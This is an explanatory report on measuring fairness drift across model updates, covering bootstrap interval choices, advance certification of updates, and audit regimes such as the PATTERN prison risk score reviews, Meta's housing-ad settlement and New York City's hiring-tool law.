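Scoring the same people with both models usually makes the comparison more precise, because an unusual sample affects both. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations, the link between the two models' predictions roughly halved the variance of the estimate when both models favoured the same group, but raised it by half when they favoured opposite groups. In that case, a sample that happens to make group A look better widens one model's measured gap and narrows the other's, so the errors add up.

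D compares two models on the people who actually appeared. If the updated model's decisions affected who applied or whose outcomes became known, the institution would have faced a different population had it kept the frozen model. In that case, D can't show how the groups would have fared without the update.

### Why small samples exaggerate gaps

When the true gap is small, the measured absolute gap is too large on average, because chance differences in either direction count as positive, as they did in the cumulative-sum chart. This error almost disappears when the true gap is large, because the same group is ahead in nearly every sample.

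Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed this problem in measures that summarise many groups. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people and a model that was 80% accurate for every group, so the true variation in accuracy between groups was zero. They calculated 95% intervals for this variation with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing cases from the sample. In 1,000 simulations, the intervals never included zero.

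Subtracting the expected chance variation corrected the estimate, but the interval still excluded zero every time because resampling the data adds more chance variation. When Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of this variation, the intervals included zero 99.7% of the time. On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true-positive rates differed across racial and age groups, but the corrected intervals did not rule out equal rates.

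Subtracting one gap from another doesn't cancel these errors if one model's true gap is much closer to zero than the other's. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the frozen model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups, while the updated model has 50% in the larger group and 55% in the smaller one, so the true gap grows by 5 points. The table shows the average results for audits of different sizes.

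| People with the outcome per period (smaller group, larger group) | Frozen gap (true value 0) | Updated gap (true value 5) | Change (true value +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 100 | 8.93 | 9.79 | +0.86 |
| 100, 400 | 4.46 | 6.13 | +1.67 |
| 500, 2,000 | 1.99 | 5.04 | +3.05 |

Adding more periods reduces the spread of the estimates but not their bias. With ten periods of the largest size, the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 32% of its value for one period, but the estimates cluster around +3.05 instead of +5. In 2,000 simulated audits of this kind, a common type of 95% interval included the true change only 12% of the time. Even so, 58% of the audits correctly found an increase, and the rest were inconclusive.

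More cases within each period do reduce the error, but they can be hard to get. If a fifth of a hospital's patients belong to the smaller group and a tenth of all patients have the outcome, the hospital would need 25,000 patients per period to reach the largest size in the table.

The error makes an update look better than it was if the update opened a gap where there was almost none. It also understates real reductions. If the order of the two models in the example were reversed, a true reduction of 5 points would appear as 3.05 points on average.

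Signed gaps, which show which group is ahead, avoid this error but can mislead when an update reverses the disparity. If an update turned a 5-point advantage for group A into a 5-point advantage for group B, the signed gap would fall by 10 points, but the groups would be as unequal as before. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model reversed its bias in this way. An auditor could report the signed gaps for each period alongside D.

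### How the choice of interval changes the verdict

To decide whether an update reduced a disparity, an auditor needs an interval around the estimated change and a margin, which is the smallest change that matters. With Ceross and Zhu's margin of 0.5 points, the auditor concludes that the disparity fell if the whole interval is below −0.5 and that it rose if the whole interval is above +0.5. If the whole interval is between those values, any change is too small to matter. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

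Two standard intervals use the same bootstrap results. The percentile interval is the middle 95% of the redrawn estimates. The basic interval flips the percentile interval around the original estimate. It assumes that if the redrawn estimates tend to be higher than the original, the original is probably higher than the true value.

In one simulated audit, the update widened the gap by 2.1 points, but the estimated change was −1.9 points. The percentile interval ran from −3.2 to +1.6, so by that method the audit was inconclusive. The basic interval ran from −5.4 to −0.6, which would wrongly count as a reduction.

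Ceross and Zhu picked that audit to illustrate the error. To see how often such errors occur, they simulated 20 histories of a model retrained at fixed intervals while the link between features and outcomes changed in the smaller group. They audited each history 100 times, with ten periods of 1,250 people. They also tried a version of the basic interval that redraws smaller samples. The results for true-positive rates were:

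| Interval | Included the true change | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | False reductions among the wrong verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 0 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 13 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller redraws | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 20 | 1,428 |

The percentile and basic intervals were equally wide and used the same data, but switching from percentile to basic turned 339 inconclusive audits into verdicts, 40 of which were wrong. An organisation that wanted a verdict to announce could make this switch without collecting new cases, and could describe either result as a 95% bootstrap interval.

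A valid 95% interval limits wrong verdicts to 5% of all audits, but the error rate among audits that reach a verdict can be higher. That rate was 3.7% (3 of 81) with the percentile interval and 10.3% (43 of 419) with the basic interval. It is also the rate readers face if organisations publish only their conclusive audits. The share of announced reductions that are false could be higher or lower than these figures, because the correct verdicts in the table include increases.

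The basic interval is sometimes better than the percentile interval. In the earlier example with a true increase of 5 points, the basic interval included the true change 69% of the time, compared with 12% for the percentile interval. It also gave the correct verdict 90% of the time rather than 58%, and never gave a wrong one. Across 64 simulated set-ups, however, the basic interval included the true change less often than the percentile interval in 41 and more often in 19.

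A more cautious method combines exact intervals for each group's rate under each model, which guarantees at least 95% coverage if the cases are independent. But it produces wider intervals. In one audit, its interval ran from −7.6 to +7.7 points, while the percentile interval ran from −0.6 to +0.9. The method can still confirm a large change. In the same audit, with 20,000 people per period, it confirmed that the false-positive gap had fallen, by an estimated 8.5 points.

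All these figures come from simulated populations and one simple kind of model, logistic regression. Ceross and Zhu also chose the 20 histories from a setting they had already studied, so the error rates show what can happen and may not be typical. An organisation could run a similar simulation with its own group sizes and base rates, then commit to an interval method before it sees the audit data.

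### Certifying updates in advance

A paired comparison only works for an update that has already happened. A regulator might prefer to know in advance which updates would leave an audited gap unchanged, so that a company could make those updates without a new audit.

Yan and Zhang (2022) studied a version of this problem in *Active Fairness Auditing*. An auditor submits cases to a company's model and sees the decisions. The company may later replace the model, as long as the new one makes the same decisions on those cases. Testing a random sample may do little to limit how much a group's approval rate can change. If group A has 2,000 members and the model approves half of the 1,000 the auditor tests, a flexible enough new model could approve all or none of the other 1,000, so group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

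The auditor can do much better if the company must choose from a known, simple family of models. Suppose every permitted model approves people above some credit score between 300 and 850. The auditor can find the cutoff with about ten cases by halving the range each time. Any permitted model that makes the same ten decisions has the same cutoff, and therefore the same gap.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) object that Yan and Zhang's approach requires the new model to match the old one so closely that the company can't meaningfully update it. For example, the company can't move its cutoff at all. Ajarra and Basu instead ask which new models would keep the same gap, even if they decide individual cases differently.

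In this version, the auditor doesn't need to know how the old model works. The company gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the old model's decisions, and the set of models it might switch to. The auditor then looks for models in that set whose demographic parity gap is within a chosen tolerance of the old model's gap.

The set is weakly auditable if an auditor can use a limited number of cases to find, with high probability, one candidate whose gap is about as close to the old gap as the set allows. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find every candidate that keeps the gap and exclude the others. For example, suppose the old gap is 8 points, the tolerance is 1 point, and four candidates have gaps of 3, 7.6, 8.3 and 15 points. A weak audit has to find either the second or the third candidate, while a strong audit has to find both and reject the other two.

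The candidate with a 3-point gap fails, although it is the most equal of the four. The certificate preserves whatever gap the company already had, however unfair. Because the definition uses absolute gaps, it would also accept a model with an 8-point gap in favour of the other group. A regulator would probably want to set a maximum gap instead and check which group the gap favours.

For a finite set of candidates, Ajarra and Basu prove that weak auditing is always possible. The number of cases that is enough grows in proportion to

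(18/ε²) × ln(8F/δ)

where F is the number of candidates, ε the tolerance and δ the accepted chance of failure. More candidates require more data because some will match the old gap in the sample by luck. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 70,000 cases for 100 candidates with a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure. A million candidates would require about 136,000, less than twice as many. These numbers are cautious. An auditor could measure a single model's gap to within 5 points with fewer than 800 people per group.

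Ajarra and Basu also state that any finite set is strongly auditable, but their argument for this is weaker. The proof covers only candidates that match the old model on every sampled case, which is a much stricter condition than having the same gap. The definition also makes no allowance for borderline cases. With a tolerance of 1 point, a candidate whose gap differs by 0.99 points should pass and one whose gap differs by 1.01 should fail, but no fixed sample size is enough to tell them apart reliably, so a practical audit would need a third verdict, "undecided".

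Many families of models are infinite because their cutoffs or weights can take any value. Whether an auditor can weakly audit such a family depends on its flexibility. The usual measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of people for whom the family can produce every possible combination of decisions. Straight-line rules with two features have a VC dimension of three, and there are eight possible combinations of decisions for three people. If two people are in group A and one is in group B, those eight combinations produce only five different gaps: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 points.

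Ajarra and Basu define an "SP dimension" that counts only these distinct patterns (SP is statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). They conclude that a family is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. The saving is modest, since auditing takes as many cases as learning the model from scratch, up to a constant factor. Real models have a finite number of parameters, so auditing them is possible in principle, but a large neural network could require an impractical amount of data.

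An auditor can't examine every model in an infinite family, so Ajarra and Basu draw a random sample of candidates and estimate the share that keeps the gap unchanged. They tested this on COMPAS data and school records, replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. In two of the tests, only 7.5% and 12.5% of the candidates kept the gap within half a point of its original size, so an update chosen without checking would usually have changed the gap by more than that.

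The estimates of the gap itself were too rough for such a small tolerance. With 1,000 cases, they were off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on the school records.

An auditor using this method would need each person's group membership, the old model's decisions and a complete list of possible replacements. A company that rents a language model could rarely supply such a list, because the provider chooses the next version. The guarantee also applies only to the population the auditor sampled, so the institution would still need to measure the gap after the update.

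### What a credible claim has to state

A hospital could state the claim that its updates "made the model fairer to women" in a form that others can check: "Over the ten quarters from January 2024 to June 2026, the average gap in true-positive rates between women and men was 2.0 points smaller under the updated model than under the frozen one (95% interval 0.9 to 3.1, margin 0.5). The rate for women was 64% under the updated model and 61% under the frozen one. For men, it was 69% and 68%." The hospital would also have to explain how it chose the cases and calculated the interval.

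A claim that an update reduced a disparity has to specify the measure, groups, periods and population. Ceross and Zhu compared frozen and updated models that predicted employment from census records in 29 states. The average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people fell by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but rose by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. Both calculations used the same models and predictions.

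The organisation should fix the margin before it sees the results and justify it by the harm that errors cause. A wider margin can reduce the number of wrong verdicts without making each verdict more reliable. In the 2,000 simulated audits, raising the margin from 0.1 to 1 point cut the number of wrong verdicts from the basic interval from 53 to 33. But the total number of verdicts fell by a larger proportion, so the share that were wrong rose from 9.2% to 11.8%.

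The sampling details should include how the organisation selected cases and learned their outcomes, how many people in each group had the outcome, and how often the models disagreed. The total number of cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The audit that wrongly found a reduction covered 1,250 people per period. In the seven periods when the models differed, the smaller group included only 100 to 128 people with the outcome, and the models disagreed about 16 to 30 of them.

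The organisation should name the interval method, explain why it suits the comparison and give the number of redraws. When Ceross and Zhu repeated the same audit with five million redraws instead of 10,000, the upper end of the basic interval moved from −0.60 to −0.50, right at the margin, so the verdict had depended partly on this software setting.

Finally, the claim should include each group's rates under both models. In the census comparison with equally weighted records, the gap shrank even though the false-positive rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher under the updated models than under the frozen ones.

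## Repeated audits required by law or court settlement

Laws and court settlements can force an institution to keep measuring gaps between groups, even when it might prefer not to. Five such schemes differ in what triggers a new assessment and what happens if the result is bad.

| Scheme | What triggers an assessment | What it measures | Who measures | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
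| PATTERN, a US federal prison risk score | A new year | Accuracy, and racial differences among people with the same score | Consultants to the Justice Department | A duty to reduce disparities as far as possible, with no set limit |
| Meta's housing ads | A fixed schedule, in practice every four months | The difference between who could see an ad and who saw it | Meta, with an outside reviewer | Possible court action |
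| New York City hiring tools | A year since the last audit | Ratios of selection rates | An independent auditor | Publication |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Continuous monitoring, and any substantial modification | Risks and performance | Mostly the provider | Correction or withdrawal |
| US pre-approved plans for medical software | Each planned change | Tests named in the plan | The manufacturer | The change stays out of use |

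### Four reviews of a prison risk score

PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) predicts whether people will reoffend within three years of leaving US federal prison. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create such a tool, review it every year and publish the results. PATTERN has a general scale, which predicts any return to federal prison or new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, and a second scale, which predicts arrests for violence. Each scale has separate versions for men and women.

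The score affects how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk can earn 15. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, published in January 2026 by Congress's audit agency, people at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before they can use their credits. On the men's general scale, anyone with more than 39 points is at medium or high risk. A man under 26 gets 35 points for his age, and completing 11 or more programmes removes only 12.

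The prisons began using version 1.2 in January 2020, and the first review found errors in it a year later. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that when consultants corrected the data behind the tool, 37 of its 60 weights changed, and about 4% of prisoners would have crossed the line between low and medium risk. Staff had also made mistakes when scoring by hand, and more than a fifth of prisoners had a different risk level from the one a computer calculated from their records. The Bureau of Prisons first corrected misprints in its scoring sheets and reassessed 1,745 people. Version 1.3, with new weights, followed in spring 2022 and was still the latest version when GAO reported.

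The reviews also check calibration across racial groups by comparing how often people with the same score reoffend. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) added people released in 2018, and its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) added those released in 2019. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the general scale overstated each group's risk compared with white people of the same sex. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

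| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Hispanic men | Asian men | Black women | Hispanic women | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 0.5* | 2.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.0* |
| 2017 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.8* |
| 2018 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 9.9* |
| 2019 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 9.9* |

The figure for Black men rose with every group of releases, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than one who did not. Across the four scales, AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 for people released from 2014 to 2017 and from 0.745 to 0.776 for those released in 2019, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the growing gap.

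The direction of the error depends on the group and the outcome. The general scale understated risk for Native Americans by 11 to 15 points relative to white people. The National Institute of Justice suggests that missing arrest records from tribal reservations may be partly responsible. On the violence scale, Black men were 4 to 5 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence.

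### A gap that grew without an update

These figures are unusually good evidence of fairness drift because neither an update to PATTERN nor the tool's own effects can explain the trend. The consultants used old records to score every group of released prisoners with version 1.3, and everyone in the table had left prison before staff began using the tool.

The link between scores and recorded reoffending seems to have changed. Between the 2018 and 2019 releases, the share of Black men who reoffended fell from 53.5% to 50.0%, while the share of white men fell only from 44.5% to 43.2%. Average scores barely moved for Black or white men, so the same score came to mean less risk for Black men, which is a concept shift. Because the data record arrests, the shift could reflect changes in policing as much as in behaviour. The trend started before the pandemic, which fell within the three-year follow-up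 of the later groups.

In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on the general scales, partly to reduce racial disparities. Among men released in 2017 who did not reoffend, the earlier cutoff put 50% of Black men and 24% of white men at medium or high risk. Among those released in 2018, the new cutoff put 39% of Black men and 19% of white men in those categories. But among men who did reoffend, the share rated low or minimum risk also rose, from 14% to 22% for Black men and from 28% to 38% for white men. The two years cover different men, so the cutoff may not account for all of the difference.

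A new cutoff does not change the scores, so it could not remove the over-prediction, as the department acknowledged. The averages in the table may also understate the problem at the cutoff, where it matters most. Among women released in 2014–15 whose scores were right at the old cutoff, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women. This 10-point gap is well above the average of 5.8.

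The National Institute of Justice called the disparity its "leading concern" in both 2023 and 2024. By then it had consulted outside experts and added a statistician to the review team. The prisons were also working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on new convictions, which might be less biased than arrest data. Nobody knew when the conviction data would be ready.

The reviews have also fallen behind. They appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. In January 2026, the August 2024 review was still the newest one of PATTERN on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*. That review covers people released up to September 2019. The next would be the first to include people whom staff had scored with PATTERN before their release, so none of the four shows how the tool performs in use or whether early release changes reoffending. GAO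 notes that the department's separate duty to report to Congress on the First Step Act expired in 2025.

Publishing full tables lets readers check the reported figures. The text of the newest review gives 5.4% as the share of white women at medium or high risk on the general scale, but its table shows 19.6%. The 5.4% figure is for the violence scale.

### Meta's housing ads

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses which users may see an ad, and Meta's software then selects which of them see it. In June 2022 the US government alleged that this software relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics, violating the Fair Housing Act. The court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to build a system it calls the Variance Reduction System.

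The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. If women make up 50% of eligible users but receive 62% of impressions (showings of the ad), the system adjusts later showings to reduce the 12-point difference. In January 2023 the two sides agreed that, by the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the housing ads covered when Meta compared the sexes, and for 81.0% when it compared estimated racial and ethnic groups, so nearly a fifth of those ads could miss the 10% mark on race or ethnicity without breaching the agreement.

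Meta and the government jointly chose a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to check compliance, and the court made the final decision in any dispute, as Marketing Dive reported. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, one about every four months, and updated the fifth that December.

Guidehouse checked whether Meta met the agreed measure. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, asked whether the measure itself was any good. They identify three weaknesses in the settlement:

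- It counts impressions instead of people. If 500 men see an ad once and 250 women see it twice, the impressions are equal although twice as many men saw the ad.
- It allows levelling down. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, Meta could close the gap by showing it to only 300 of each.
- It lets Meta apply the system only to small advertisers. Since the targets are percentages of ads, a few very large campaigns would make little difference to them.

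These points show what the settlement permits, and Meta may not have used every loophole. Imana and colleagues also ran experiments with real ads. They found that the system reduced the differences between eligible and actual audiences but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached. If that cost rose from 10 cents to 12, for example, a $100 budget would reach 833 people instead of 1,000. Guidehouse could have confirmed that Meta met every target without noticing the higher cost.

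The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight of Meta would last until 27 June 2026. The targets and outside reviews ended then unless the court or the parties extended the agreement. The department's case page was last updated in January 2025, so it does not cover the final 17 months. The Fair Housing Act still applies. Outside researchers can repeat the advertising experiments, but they can't make Meta respond to the results.

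### New York City's yearly hiring audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

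impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, though other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio measures only demographic parity and can't show whether the tool overlooks qualified women. An auditor may also combine data from several employers, so the published figure may not describe any one employer's applicants.

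Few employers have published the audit reports or candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The investigators could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with an embarrassing audit result therefore has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply.

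The city has done little to test those conclusions. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's enforcement agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Neither review shows whether hiring gaps have narrowed, which would be hard to determine with so few published audits.

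### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places continuing duties on providers of high-risk systems but does not require a yearly audit. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include many that rank job applicants, score borrowers or assess welfare claims.

- **Article 9** requires a provider to manage risks throughout a system's life and to update its assessment regularly, using what it learns after release.
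- **Article 15** covers feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.
- **Article 72** requires a plan for monitoring the system in use. The provider must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it operates.

A policing model with fixed weights doesn't learn after release, but the patrols it directs can still distort the records used to train its replacement. On a strict reading, the duty in Article 15 would not cover this feedback loop, although a provider could address it under Article 9.

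The Act also does not specify how to measure gaps between groups, and for most of these systems providers carry out the required assessment themselves. They must repeat it after a substantial modification, meaning a change that they did not plan for at the start and that affects either the system's compliance or its purpose. A provider that finds its system in breach must correct, withdraw or disable it.

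The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider needs to check the outcome of that proposal before relying on any of these dates.

### Approving medical updates in advance

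The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review changes to medical software that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets manufacturers instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application if they pass the tests.

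Suppose a company sells a model that detects skin cancer and plans to retrain it on new photographs. The plan could require that the true-positive rate not fall by more than 2 percentage points for any skin tone. If a retrained model fails this requirement, the company has to keep the old version or apply for a separate review. This automatic consequence makes the plan stricter than New York's rule, and it takes effect before the new version is used on patients.

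This protection depends on the tests in the plan. If they measured only average accuracy, the manufacturer could release an update that helped most patients but harmed a small group. The manufacturer also runs the tests only when it changes the product, so they would not detect a gap that opened because different patients had started to use it. The manufacturer would need separate monitoring for that.

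### Whether measurement led to correction

The reviews of PATTERN led to corrections where the fault was clear and the remedy uncontroversial, such as misprints and wrong weights. They did not lead to a fix for the over-prediction, which would require someone to choose between unattractive options. Subtracting points by race would probably bring a constitutional challenge. Removing criminal history might lower accuracy, and usable conviction data did not yet exist. The law required less disparity but set no target or deadline.

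The settlement gave Meta a numerical target and a deadline under court supervision, and Meta's system reduced the difference that the settlement measured. This suggests that a firm target works better than a general duty, but the comparison is weak because Meta could change who saw an ad within hours, while the Justice Department had to wait three years to learn who had reoffended. A firm target also gives an institution a reason to improve the measured figure even if other results get worse, such as the number of people reached. A law that rewards institutions for reporting a reduction should also specify the statistical method in advance, because the choice of interval can make an inconclusive audit look like a success.

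New York's law relies on publicity. This could work if applicants, journalists or regulators compared the published ratios and acted on them, but most employers have not published any.

### Fixed dates or triggers

PATTERN is the best example of why audits should have fixed dates. Its over-prediction for Black men grew from 0.5 to 6.6 points while a single version of the tool was in use, so a rule that required a new audit only after a software change would not have triggered one. Fixed dates are also easy to enforce, because anyone can see when a report is late. Between audits, an auditor can build up enough cases to study small groups, and can then compare the same measure from year to year.

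Repeated audits work badly for systems that change often. If an update can happen at any time, an institution that audits once a year will start its next audit an average of six months after the update, and will then have to wait for outcomes. Much can happen between audits of rented language models. A year after four such models were audited, Facchini could still use only one. Neither New York's law nor the city's rules set a limit on how much a hiring tool may change during the year before it needs another audit.

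Triggers fix this, but the company usually decides which changes count. Suppose a rule requires an audit whenever an update widens a gap by at least 1 point. Ten updates that each add 0.9 points would widen it by 9 points without an audit. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the company to compare each update with the last audited version instead of the previous one.

Frequent audits also cost more. Suppose a company updates its model 12 times a year, a full audit costs $20,000, and a short test on stored cases costs $1,000. A full audit of every update would cost $240,000 a year, while one full audit plus a short test of each update would cost $32,000. The yearly full audit is still necessary because the short tests will miss changes in the population.

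A combined rule would therefore set a maximum interval between audits and also require one when the system is updated, a monitor raises an alarm or staff receive new instructions. It could also require early results when outcomes take years to observe. For Black men released from federal prison in 2018, the over-prediction was already 6.9 points after one year, compared with 5.0 after three, so the department could have seen the problem two years sooner. For Black women, it grew from 2.5 points after one year to 6.9 after three. An early result can justify a faster investigation, but the later review should go ahead even if the early result is reassuring.
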